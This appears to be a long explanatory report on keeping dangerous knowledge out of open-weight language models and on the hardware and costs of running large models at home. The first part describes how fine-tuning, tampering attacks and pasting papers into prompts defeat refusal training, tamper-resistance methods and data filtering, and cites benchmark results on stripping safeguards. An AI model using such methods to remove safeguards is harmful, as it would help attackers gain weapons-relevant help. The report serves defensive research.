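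The researchers tested the result with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model could score 46% on the standard set by always choosing the longest answer, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a harder format in which the model never saw the choices side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

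The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models further on relevant scientific text. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens, which O'Brien and colleagues say is more than ten times what earlier safeguards had survived. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a finished model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. Before any tampering, it suppressed the knowledge about as well as filtering did, but it quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopaedia articles. The same fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' scores on the dangerous material.

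The researchers saw no loss of general ability on tests of common sense, reading and 53 academic subjects outside biology. They also tested school and college biology, but left out virology and medical genetics because these overlap too much with the material they had removed. The result is therefore reassuring for most users, but gives little evidence of what a virologist would lose.

Filtering failed when the researchers put the information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given each question with its abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this at first, but no combination of defences survived both fine-tuning and a prompt containing the answer.

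How much that matters depends on what an attacker can find. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the dangerous paper, a person could use the tool without the model. But a person may not know what to search for or how to combine several papers. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own field better than novices do, and that the same may be true of models. If so, a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge would still be less useful to an attacker than one that has it. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

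The retraining was also small, at 300 million tokens, or about 1/1,800 of the models' original training data. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost, but they think good data would be harder to get. The research dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous dataset would probably require rarer expertise.

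That cost would deter many individuals, but only one person has to pay it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that somebody who has made a harmful version of a model can pass it on to any number of others. It also says that altering the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which limits who can make a harmful version to well-resourced groups but does not limit who can use it.

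### Training a model to resist changes

Filtering requires a developer to decide what to leave out before an expensive training run. Protecting a finished model would be much more convenient, and researchers seemed to have found a way to do it when *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR. During training, this method repeatedly simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model, then adjusts the original weights so that the simulated attack achieves less. The researchers applied it both to refusals and to knowledge about weapons. They reported that it was the first method to hold up under their tests, and concluded that progress on the problem was "tractable".

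Other researchers got worse results. Casper and colleagues found that papers proposing a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful fine-tuning examples, while outside teams testing the same kinds of defence usually break them within several hundred steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also puts the limit at several hundred. The results differ partly because inventors tend to test a defence against the attacks it was built for. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it had struggled against fine-tuning and made the model less fluent in earlier tests.

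Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest later test, *TamperBench*, which subjected 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences, to nine kinds of tampering. For each model and kind of tampering, they tried many settings and kept the most damaging one that lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test by no more than a tenth. This limit matters because careless tampering can leave a model that agrees to everything but is too incompetent to help. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0, for a refusal, to 1, for a specific and convincing answer.

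All 21 models could be made to score above 0.74. The worst score for the model protected with TAR was 0.12 lower than for the same model without protection. But the protected model got only about 18% on the general knowledge test before any tampering, compared with about 45% for the original. Some of the drop came from not following the answer format, but most came from wrong answers. Few people would choose to run such a model. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves to three models, it helped slightly on one and had no effect on the other two.

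They also tested six other defences on the same three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. The defences did better against a much weaker attack. A method called Booster, after the researchers tuned its settings, cut one model's score under that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Another method somewhat reduced the damage from harmless fine-tuning. These defences may help a hospital avoid accidentally weakening a model's safeguards when retraining it, but they would not stop someone who was trying to remove the safeguards.

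A high score on *TamperBench* doesn't prove that a model would help anyone do harm, because a convincing answer can be wrong. Most of the models tested had 8 billion weights or fewer, although two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion, were about as easy to alter. *TamperBench* studied only defences based on refusal, so its results aren't evidence against filtering.

### Putting dangerous knowledge in a removable part

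A model trained on filtered data can't provide the missing knowledge to anyone, including vaccine researchers. A developer that wanted to sell those researchers a model with that knowledge and publish one without it would have to train two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to get both from a single training run. Amodei called this work by AE Studio and Anthropic promising in the statement Anthropic published in July.

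Their method, GRAM, adds small modules to each layer of the model, one for each sensitive subject, beside a large core. In their main experiment there were four modules, so the output of a layer was

h_out = E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + m₃E₃(h) + m₄E₄(h) + m₅E₅(h)

Here h is the layer's input, E₁ is the core, the other E's are the modules, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if off. When the training text is about virology, the core and the virology module work together. The program always adjusts the module but adjusts the core only half the time, so most of the specialist knowledge collects in the module. With ordinary text, the program trains the core and sometimes switches on a random module so that the core learns to work with or without it. After training, the developer can switch off any module, so one training run with four modules yields sixteen possible combinations.

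For an open release, the developer would have to delete the sensitive modules from the file, because anyone with the weights could switch disabled modules back on. The developer could keep the complete model on its own servers for customers it had checked.

Roland and colleagues tested this on a model with 800 million weights. They treated four subjects as sensitive: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a little-used programming language that stood in for specialised code. They measured how well each version predicted text on a subject, and scored it by the share of normal training needed to reach the same performance. A score of 0.6 means the version does as well as an ordinary model stopped 60% of the way through training. GRAM came close to separately filtered models in both what it kept and what it removed, using a fifth of the training computation.

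GRAM did better than filtering when the labels were incomplete, as they usually are in real data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* was set to catch 98% of its targets, only 44% of the documents it flagged were actually targets. Loosening the filter to keep more harmless text would also let more dangerous text through. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of their training text, the filtered model scored 0.85 on the subjects they wanted to remove and GRAM scored 0.60, where lower is better. They think that once labelled examples have made a module specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changes that module too.

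Predicting the text of a virology paper depends largely on knowing ordinary English, so a score of 0.60 may indicate less remaining virology than it seems to. Roland and colleagues trained models from 50 million to 5 billion weights and found that the gap between retained and removed subjects widened as the models grew. That is encouraging, but the largest model was still more than 200 times smaller than Amazon's Ergo, and they trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes.

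The evidence on tampering is more limited. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the missing subjects with about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did, but Roland and colleagues say that anyone with much more data should expect to recover some of the knowledge under either method.

Shilov and colleagues used an earlier version of the idea to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights, trained on Wikipedia, and measured how much further training would restore it. Bringing the model's biology back to the level of an ordinary model took 92 million tokens. Models trained on filtered data needed 85 to 92 million, and a model that had learned biology and then been put through "unlearning" needed 13 million. Removal was therefore about as durable as filtering, though keeping the biology in a separate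 part of the model made general training about 6% slower.

Roland and colleagues list other gaps. They don't know how the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant would affect the separation between core and modules. They measured how well the models predict text, which usually goes with practical ability but isn't the same thing. They also think large developers may not want the extra complexity. For now, GRAM is best seen as a cheaper and more forgiving way to get the benefits of filtering. It shares filtering's main weakness, since nothing in the method would stop a user from pasting a virology paper into the prompt.

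### What researchers cannot yet measure

Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems, and several of them make it hard to say whether any safeguard is good enough. There is no standard test of resistance to tampering. Most studies look at fine-tuning, but people also compress models, merge them with others and remove parts of them, all of which can weaken safeguards. Nobody knows which combinations a tester must try before concluding that a model is safe, and trying them all would take too many resources. A model that passes may therefore still be vulnerable to attacks that weren't tested.

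Researchers also disagree on how to measure a defence's strength. The same defence can look stronger or weaker depending on whether they count training steps, tokens, money or effort. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a defence that impresses other researchers by withstanding that many may barely hinder an attacker. The cost of finding suitable training text probably matters more, but nobody has measured it for truly dangerous subjects.

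Filtering is also harder for larger models. They learn more from each example, so a few documents that slip through may do more damage, and they can sometimes infer a fact from scattered harmless text. It isn't clear how thorough a filter for a trillion-weight model would have to be. Developers can't easily experiment to find out, because a mistake in the filter may not show until the end of a long training run.

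Outsiders have trouble checking what developers did. A developer could in principle use cryptography to prove that it left certain data out without publishing the rest, but Casper and colleagues say this takes too much computation for models of this size. They reviewed the technical reports for ten widely downloaded language models from 2025 and found that six mentioned safety-related data curation, some in no more than three sentences. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what happened after deliberate tampering, and none of the reports mentioned training a model to resist tampering. Developers may do more than they report, but buyers and regulators can't take unreported work into account.

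In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues likewise identify how well these techniques work in the real world as a key gap in the evidence, even as large developers begin to use them. The research so far supports using filtering as a layer of protection, but doesn't yet justify approving a dangerous model for publication because its developer filtered the data.

### Which dangers can be separated from useful skill

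Biological weapons are the most promising case for filtering training data. The relevant knowledge consists largely of precise facts in specialised documents with an unusual vocabulary, so a simple blocklist could clear most of the training data without further review. Few people outside the life sciences need those facts. Amodei also sees the worst imbalance between attack and defence in biology, so even a partial safeguard there could be valuable.

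The gap in the model's knowledge probably has to be fairly wide for the protection to last. Casper and colleagues conclude from existing studies that filtering out a whole scientific field gives more durable protection than filtering out a niche topic. They don't settle why, but a model may be able to fill a small gap from what it knows about neighbouring subjects. A wider gap also means losing more useful knowledge. Vaccine developers, for example, need much of the same virology as someone who wants to make a weapon.

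Hacking ability is much harder to separate from useful skills. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to understand what the program does, and it needs the same understanding to program well. A developer could remove articles about break-ins from the training data, but the model would still learn from ordinary code how software works and fails. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones.

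Roland and colleagues filled GRAM's cybersecurity module with academic papers on the subject and left ordinary code in the core. Their results show that a developer can separate out much of the research literature, but they didn't test whether the remaining model could still break into a computer. General skill may matter more than knowledge of that literature, since OpenAI's retrained gpt-oss failed at hacking mostly through ordinary mistakes that developers are working to eliminate for every kind of task.

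Removing hacking knowledge would also hurt defenders. A model that had never learned about attack commands or malicious code would have been of little use to Hugging Face's investigators.

Filtering works badly against harmful behaviour that doesn't depend on special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained without toxic and other harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien's team suggests that a model doesn't need precise facts to be abusive or to go along with a bad request, and that some exposure to harmful text may help it learn what to avoid. The same reasoning probably applies to an agent that ignores its instructions, since no particular set of documents teaches it to do that.

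A developer could therefore publish a strong general model that knows much less about dangerous biology, with some evidence that restoring the knowledge would take substantial resources. It could not do the same for hacking without giving up much of the programming ability that most users want.

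## What it takes to run a large model on your own machine

Anyone can download Kimi K3, Moonshot's model with 2.8 trillion weights, but few people own a computer that can hold it in memory. The files take up about 1.56 TB, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*, which is nearly fifty times the memory of the best gaming graphics card. Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that data centres use.

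How much memory a computer has largely determines which models it can run, and how quickly it can read that memory largely determines how fast they run. A buyer can estimate both from a few published numbers.

### Memory for the weights

The computer has to store every weight, and each weight takes a certain number of bits. A byte is eight bits, so:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

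At 16 bits, a common precision for training, a model with 30 billion weights takes 60 GB of memory. At 4 bits it takes 15 GB, which fits on a gaming card with 32 GB. Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion weights, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), so at 4 bits it takes about 525 GB. Kimi K3 takes 1.4 TB, so its weights alone would fill 44 of the 32 GB cards, which together could draw about 25 kilowatts.

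Real files are usually bigger than the formula suggests. vLLM's *Muse Glimmer 30B* lists versions of Meta's 30-billion-weight model at 59.58 GB for 16 bits, 32.78 GB for 8 bits and 25.42 GB for 4 bits. The 4-bit version is about 10 GB larger than the estimate because it stores only the main text-processing weights at 4 bits, as Classmethod's *I tried running Meta's open-weight Muse Glimmer 30B on DGX Spark* explains. The image encoder and the tables that convert between tokens and numbers stay at higher precision. Another 4-bit version, which compresses more of the model, takes 15.88 GB.

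The difference between a large model's calculated size and its actual file size can decide whether it fits in memory. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights, so at 4 bits per weight it should take 408 GB and fit in a desktop with 512 GB of memory. The actual 4-bit file is about 493 GB, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* (2026). Apple's machine-learning team says the model can't fit on a single machine once working memory is included.

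### Storing each weight in fewer bits

Reducing the number of bits per weight is called quantisation. Four bits can represent only 16 values. In the simplest method, the software divides the weights into small blocks, chooses a scale for each block, and replaces every weight with the nearest of 16 evenly spaced values. If the values in a block are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. Storing an 8-bit scale for every 16 weights adds half a bit per weight, which is one reason 4-bit files exceed the estimate.

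The loss of quality can be small. Notebookcheck, a computer-review site, reports that a version of Muse Glimmer for machines with 32 GB of memory lost 0.2% accuracy on average across 15 benchmarks. A 17 GB version, which is less than a third the size of the original and fits on a graphics card with 24 GB, lost 1.0%.

Losses on particular tasks can be larger than the average, and small losses may add up over a long job. Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right 99% of the time, and quantisation lowers that to 98%. If a single mistake ruins the job, the agent's chance of finishing 100 steps falls from 37% to 13%. Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the effect would usually be smaller.

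People also go below 4 bits to fit very large models. *How to Run Kimi K2.5 Locally on Mac Studio M3 Ultra*, a guide by the web agency Tenten, gives three sizes for Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model with a trillion weights. It takes roughly 2 TB at full precision, 600 GB as Moonshot released it and 240 GB at about 1.8 bits per weight. Moonshot had already compressed the model to 4 bits, as it later did with K3. That was the safest part of the compression, and going further usually reduces quality more.

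### Memory for the text

A model also needs memory for the text it is working on. For every token, each layer of the model calculates two lists of numbers, a "key" and a "value", which it uses again when it processes later tokens. The computer keeps them so that it doesn't have to recalculate the whole text each time. Within a layer, the model divides these numbers among several groups called heads. The memory for each token is therefore:

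bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

A model with 64 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per number uses 262,144 bytes of memory per token. A text of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, takes 26 GB. That is more than the weights of a 30-billion-weight model, which take 15 GB at 4 bits each. On a 32 GB card, those weights would leave room for about 65,000 tokens, or somewhat fewer in practice because the software also uses memory.

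Newer designs need much less memory to hold the text they are processing. In Muse Glimmer, 32 attention heads share two sets of keys and values, according to LMSYS's *SGLang Adds Day-0 Support for Muse Glimmer* (2026), a post from the group behind a free program for running models. PyTorch's *Fast, On Device Agentic AI with Muse Glimmer on ExecuTorch* (2026) reports that 13 of the model's 52 layers keep the whole text. The other 39 keep only the latest 2,048 tokens.

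Classmethod ran the model on Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer with 128 GB of memory, and fit 4.8 million tokens in 76.6 GiB. That is about 17 kilobytes per token, a fifteenth of the figure in the example above, so the novel would take 1.7 GB. For models of this kind, fitting the weights in memory is now a much bigger obstacle than fitting the text.

### Memory speed

To produce one token, the processor has to read every weight that the model uses for that token. With a single user, it can do the arithmetic much faster than the memory can deliver the weights. The speed therefore has a ceiling:

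tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Bandwidth is the amount of data the processor can read from memory each second. For Nvidia's RTX 5090, the top gaming card, it is about 1,790 GB per second. A dense model uses all its weights for every token. At 4 bits each, 30 billion weights take up 15 GB, so a dense model of that size can't exceed 1,790 ÷ 15, or about 119 tokens per second. With a real file of about 18 GB, the limit is closer to 100.

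LMSYS measured Muse Glimmer on several machines, and the table compares some of its results with the ceiling for each. The DGX Spark's bandwidth is 273 GB per second, according to EXO Labs' *NVIDIA DGX Spark™ + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference*. The RTX PRO 6000 is a workstation card with 96 GB of memory and the same bandwidth as the RTX 5090.

| Machine | Size of the model | Ceiling for one user (tokens per second) | Measured, one user | Measured total, eight users |
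|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | about 18 GB | 100 | 63.9 | 501 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 60 GB | 30 | 25.7 | 200 |
| DGX Spark | about 18 GB | 15 | 12.1 | 92 |
| DGX Spark | 60 GB | 4.6 | 4.4 | 35 |

The formula predicts the slower results well. The RTX 5090 falls further short of its predicted maximum speed, probably because small fixed delays matter more when each token takes only a few hundredths of a second. Quantisation also makes the model faster because the processor has fewer bytes to read. On the DGX Spark, the 4-bit version is nearly three times as fast as the 16-bit one.

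Twelve tokens per second is faster than most people read, so it is enough for a chat. It is slow for an agent that writes tens of thousands of tokens before anyone looks at the result.

The ceiling applies when the computer reads the weights once for each token, but speculative decoding can produce several tokens per read. A small extra model predicts the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass and keeps those that match its own predictions. Meta supplies a 5 GB model for this, called DFlash, which predicts 16 tokens at a time. By Meta's own measurements, reported by Notebookcheck, it raises Muse Glimmer's speed on an RTX 5090 from 74.9 to 233.4 tokens per second. On a MacBook with Apple's M5 Max chip, the speed rises from 26.6 to 50.2. The gain depends on how often the small model's predictions are right, so predictable text such as code benefits most.

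### Mixture-of-experts models

A dense model of K3's size would be almost useless on a home machine. Apple's fastest desktop, the Mac Studio with the M5 Ultra chip, has up to 512 GB of memory and a memory bandwidth of 1.2 TB per second, according to Apple (2026). Even if it could hold the model's 1.4 TB of weights, it would need more than a second to read them for each token.

K3 avoids this because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its expert layers contains 896 blocks of weights, called "experts", and a small component called a router picks 16 of them for each token. In total, the model uses 104 billion weights per token, or 52 GB at 4 bits. A machine with the M5 Ultra's bandwidth and enough memory could generate at most 23 tokens per second.

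Mistral Large 4 uses 52 billion weights per token. At 4 bits per weight, the same machine would have to read 26 GB for each token, which limits it to 46 tokens per second. But the full set of weights takes 525 GB, slightly more than the machine's 512 GB of memory. At 3 bits, the weights would take 394 GB and the limit would rise to about 62 tokens per second, with some loss of quality.

An early test by EXO Labs, which makes software for linking computers, shows how much the design helps. *Running DeepSeek V3 671B on M4 Mac Mini Cluster* gives speeds for three models on the same eight Mac Minis. The dense Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, produced 0.88 tokens per second, and a dense Llama with 70 billion produced 3.89. DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion per token, produced 5.37.

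The computer still has to store all the experts because the router picks different ones for each token. If K3's router picked at random, each expert would have a 1.8% chance of being selected for each token, and about 97% of the experts would have been used after 200 tokens. Real routers select some experts more often than others, but a page or two of output probably still needs most of the model.

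This design reduces the memory bandwidth a model needs much more than the amount of memory it needs. It therefore suits a desktop with a lot of fairly slow memory better than a gaming card, which has a small amount of very fast memory.

### When the model does not fit

Software can keep part of a model in slower storage, which is called offloading. On a computer with a graphics card, that part usually goes in main memory. An ordinary desktop's main memory delivers roughly 100 GB per second, about an eighteenth as much as the RTX 5090's own memory.

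When even part of a model sits in main memory, reading that part can take most of the time. If a dense 60 GB model is split evenly between the graphics card and main memory, the card reads its half in 17 milliseconds for each token, but reading the other half takes 300. The computer produces about three tokens per second, whereas a card large enough for the whole model would produce about thirty. Thunder Compute, a company that rents out graphics chips, cites user reports of fewer than ten tokens per second for Mistral Small 4 on a 24 GB card, because most of the model sits in main memory.

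Mixture-of-experts models slow down less than other models when they don't fit on the graphics card. The software can keep the weights that every token needs on the card and put the experts in main memory. Main memory is slower to read, but each token uses only a few of the experts.

A model that doesn't fit in memory can run from the disk instead. SQLite Cloud, a database company, has published a free program called WASTE that reads experts from disk as the router picks them. Its developers reported on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page that they compressed K3's experts to 3 bits, which shrank the model to just over 1 TB, and ran it on a MacBook Pro with 64 GB of memory. For each token, the laptop has to read about 17 GB of experts from a disk that delivers 12.8 GB per second, so the reading alone takes more than a second. The laptop produced 0.32 to 0.34 tokens per second, so a 500-token answer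 would take about 25 minutes. With the model on an external USB drive, a single token took 13 seconds.

The developers checked the program's calculations against a reference implementation. This check is good evidence that the program works, but it doesn't measure how much the extra compression hurts K3's answers. The developers report an error of 19.4% for the 3-bit weights, compared with 15.2% for a 4-bit version.

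Other hobbyists have used the same technique. Willison (2026) reports that one ran Kimi K2.5 on a laptop with 96 GB of memory, and another ran a model with 397 billion weights on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens per second. At these speeds a person could use a laptop to generate a few pages overnight, but could hardly use it for coding or conversation.

### Linking several machines

Several computers can pool their memory to run a model. The software can give each machine some of the model's layers, and each machine runs its layers and passes a small result to the next. This lets a larger model fit, but it doesn't speed up one user's output, because each token still has to go through the machines in turn. Alternatively, the software can split every layer across all the machines, which then read their shares at the same time. MindStudio's *How to Run Kimi K3 Locally on a 4-Mac Studio Cluster* explains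 that a model's dimensions must divide evenly among the machines for this second method, so people use two, four or eight.

When machines split every layer between them, they have to combine their results many times per token, and the delay of each exchange matters more than the amount of data. Suppose a model has 60 layers and the machines make two exchanges per layer. If each exchange takes 300 microseconds, the exchanges add 36 milliseconds to every token, so the machines can't exceed 28 tokens per second, however fast their memory is. At 50 microseconds per exchange, the total falls to 6 milliseconds.

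In late 2025, Apple let linked Macs read one another's memory directly. Geerling (2025), in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, reports that the communication delay between machines fell from 300 microseconds to under 50. A four-Mac cluster running Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights, went from 5 to 25 tokens per second, according to Creative Strategies' *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster*.

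Jeff Geerling, who reviews hardware, tested a cluster of four Mac Studios that Apple had lent him. Together they had 1.5 TB of memory and cost just under $40,000. Kimi K2 Thinking, which uses 32 billion of its trillion weights per token, ran at about 30 tokens per second. He found the cluster fast when it worked, but the software was a pre-release version and he often had to restart all the machines.

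Extra machines added much more memory than speed. AppleInsider's *AI calculations on Mac cluster gets a big boost* gives Geerling's results for DeepSeek V3.1, which fits on one of the larger Macs. The model ran at 21.1 tokens per second on one machine, 27.8 on two and 32.5 on four, so four machines were only about one and a half times as fast as one. Apple claims a speed-up of up to three times with four of its newer Macs, which may be the best case.

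K3 is harder to run. MindStudio describes how Alex Ziskind, who tests AI hardware, ran it on four Mac Studios with 512 GB of memory each, which cost about $16,000 apiece. He used a version compressed to 817 GB, or about 2.3 bits per weight, and it produced 14.7 tokens per second. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports 62 tokens per second from Moonshot's own service, which ran the model without the extra compression. MindStudio thinks two machines would leave too little memory for long texts, although the four used only about 800 GB in total.

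The Macs were also slow at reading prompts. A computer can process many prompt tokens each time it reads the weights, so this step depends more on how fast it calculates. K3 needs about 208 billion operations per token, two for each weight in use. EXO Labs puts the older M3 Ultra chip at about 26 trillion operations per second, so four could read at most 500 tokens per second. Ziskind's cluster read 238. At that speed, an agent that had to read 100,000 tokens of existing code would take seven minutes to start its answer.

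The cluster took about four hours to build a web application that a cloud service finished in about 15 minutes. The cloud service used different models, including GPT-5.6 and Opus 5, so hardware may not explain the whole difference. Apple says the M5 Ultra has up to 4.3 times the M3 Ultra's peak computing power for AI, which should shorten the wait for long prompts.

Muse Spark Open is the first very large model that a developer has optimised for the new machines. It uses 42 billion weights per token, according to Digital Trends' *Meta wants you to run its powerful new AI model*. Those weights take up about 25 GB of the 4-bit file. Two M5 Ultra machines can generate at most about 48 tokens per second if they work in turn, or 95 if they split every layer. Results from older clusters suggest the actual speed will be well below 95.

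### Why data centres produce tokens more cheaply

Once a computer has read a weight from memory, it can use it for several people's tokens at once, which is called batching. In LMSYS's test, an RTX 5090 produced 63.9 tokens per second for one user and 501 in total for eight. Each of the eight got about 63, so adding seven users barely slowed the first.

Serving more users at once raises total output until the arithmetic takes as long as reading the model from memory. A DGX Spark needs 55 milliseconds to read a 15 GB model but, at about 100 trillion operations per second, only 0.6 milliseconds to calculate one user's token. In principle, it could serve about 90 users before reaching that limit. An M3 Ultra reads the same model in 18 milliseconds and needs 2.3 milliseconds per token, so its limit is about eight users. Long texts lower these numbers because each user's text needs its own memory.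 LMSYS found that serving eight users on an M5 Pro, a laptop chip, raised total output by a factor of only 3.4, which fits this pattern.

Mixture-of-experts models need even more users to get the full benefit. With one user, K3 reads 16 experts in each layer. With 200 users, it reads nearly all 896, and each expert works on only a few tokens. A host therefore needs enough chips to hold the model and, to keep them busy, the very large number of simultaneous requests that a popular service gets and a household doesn't.

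Mistral charges $2.10 per million output tokens for its hosted Large 4 model. A $40,000 cluster running a model of similar size at 30 tokens per second, day and night, would produce 2.6 million tokens a day, which Mistral would sell for about $5.44. At that rate, the cluster would take twenty years to produce $40,000 worth of tokens, and the owner would also have to pay for electricity.

That estimate is somewhat harsh because it leaves out input tokens, which agents use in large numbers and for which Mistral charges $0.70 per million. A home user can also lower the cost per token by running several agents at once and batching their requests. iClarified's *Apple shows how to run AI agents locally on Mac with MLX* describes Apple software that does this. But most people leave their computers idle for much of the day, which raises the cost again.

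### What the hardware costs in late 2026

The table compares machines a private buyer might consider. The estimate of the largest model each can run assumes 0.6 bytes per weight, which is typical of real 4-bit files, and leaves 15% of the memory free for text and other software. Both Nvidia prices are from 2025, and the one for the RTX 5090 comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. The M5 Max Mac price comes from Digital Trends' *Apple’s M5 Ultra Mac Studio gets a huge AI boost* (2026), and the 512 GB Mac price comes from TechRadar. The 256 GB Mac price is a quarter of the $38,000 that Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026) gives for four of them.

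| Tier | Product | Memory | Bandwidth | Price | Largest model at about 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming card | One RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1.8 TB/s | Under $2,500 (2025) | 45 billion weights |
| High-memory desktop | Mac Studio, M5 Max | Up to 128 GB | Up to 0.6 TB/s | From $2,499; more with full memory | 180 billion |
| High-memory desktop | Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 256 GB | 1.2 TB/s | About $9,500 | 360 billion |
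| High-memory desktop | Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 512 GB | 1.2 TB/s | From $22,299 | 700 billion |
| Multi-card workstation | Four RTX 5090s | 128 GB | 1.8 TB/s per card | Under $10,000 for the cards (2025) | 180 billion |
| Multi-card workstation | Four RTX PRO 6000s | 384 GB | 1.8 TB/s per card | About $34,000 for the cards (2025) | 540 billion |
| Linked desktops | Two 512 GB Mac Studios | 1 TB | 1.2 TB/s per machine | About $44,600 | 1.4 trillion |
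| Linked desktops | Four 512 GB Mac Studios | 2 TB | 1.2 TB/s per machine | About $89,200 | 2.9 trillion |

A single gaming card runs Muse Glimmer comfortably, and a 512 GB desktop can hold DeepSeek V3.1. Amazon's Ergo and Mistral Large 4 each need two of those desktops, and K3, as Moonshot released it, needs four. The workstations have more bandwidth relative to their memory capacity, but four RTX PRO 6000 cards can draw about 2.4 kilowatts, more than an ordinary American wall socket supplies. Geerling's Macs each used less than 250 watts.

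The larger machines would have cost much less a year and a half earlier. When Apple launched the M3 Ultra Mac Studio in March 2025, a version with 512 GB of memory cost $9,499, according to TechRadar. Memory then became scarce as AI data centres competed for it. Apple stopped selling the 512 GB version in March 2026 and the 256 GB version by May, leaving a maximum of 96 GB. In late June it raised the price of that remaining model by $1,300.

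The larger memory sizes returned with the M5 Ultra, but at much higher prices. Upgrading from 96 GB to 512 GB cost $4,000 in 2025, or about $9.60 per gigabyte, and now costs $15,500, or about $37 per gigabyte. Memory costs rose roughly 350% in a year, according to figures from the market-research company IDC cited by TechRadar, so Apple's increase is no larger than the market's. Apple doesn't publish what it pays for memory, so outsiders can't tell how much of the increase is profit.

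The shortage is worst for the densest memory. Upgrading a Mac from 96 GB to 256 GB costs $25 per gigabyte, while upgrading from 256 GB to 512 GB costs $45 per gigabyte. As a result, four Macs with 256 GB each are cheaper than two with 512 GB each, although either set has 1 TB of memory in total and can run Muse Spark Open.

Apple's new machine has about 50% more bandwidth than the old one, so a model that fits should run faster. But a buyer with about $9,500 could get 512 GB of memory in March 2025 and can get only 256 GB in late 2026. By the table's estimate, the largest model a buyer can run on that budget has fallen from about 700 billion weights to 360 billion. Over roughly the same period, the largest open-weight models grew from DeepSeek's 671 billion weights to K3's 2.8 trillion. TechRadar sees little sign that prices will fall soon, since memory costs are still rising and Apple has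 not promised to hold its prices.

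## How far home hardware trails the most capable systems

Nobody can run the most capable models of late 2026 at home, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their weights. Running the largest open models takes linked desktops that cost tens of thousands of dollars. But many people don't need the newest model, and how long a given level of ability takes to reach home computers matters more to them. By April 2026, a single gaming graphics card could run a model that scored about as well on a broad set of tests as the best closed models of a year earlier. That may be enough for someone who was satisfied with those earlier models, but it is of little help to someone facing an attacker who has a current one.

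Researchers call the time between a frontier model reaching some level of performance and an open model, or one running on a home computer, matching it the "capability lag". Estimates of the lag depend a good deal on the tests used and on what counts as a match.

### Gaming cards up to August 2025

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how far the best open models that fit on a single gaming card lag behind frontier models. It first worked out how large a model each generation of Nvidia card could hold at about 4 bits per weight, with room for about 8,000 tokens of text. It set the limit at 28 billion weights for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. It then looked for the best open models within those limits and fitted a straight line through the top scores over time. It did the same for frontier models and measured the lag as the average time between the two lines.

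| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of several benchmarks | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Questions from many academic subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Which of two answers people prefer | 12.4 months |

A Qwen3 model with about 30 billion weights scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index in late July 2025, a little under eight months after OpenAI's o1 scored 52 in December 2024.

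Epoch AI summarised the lag as 6 to 12 months. The three shorter estimates are not independent, because the Artificial Analysis index includes the other two benchmarks. The lag was longest on LM Arena, the only measure based on people's preferences. This is consistent with Epoch AI's warning that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks. The lag in everyday use may therefore be somewhat longer than most of the estimates in the table.

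The memory allowance for text was also small. Epoch AI noted that reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, could average 20,000 tokens per answer. In the kind of model it assumed, that much text takes about 15 GiB of memory, which would cut the RTX 5090's limit from 40 billion weights to about 25 billion. Newer designs such as Muse Glimmer need far less memory for text, so this objection is now much weaker.

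### The same comparison in 2026

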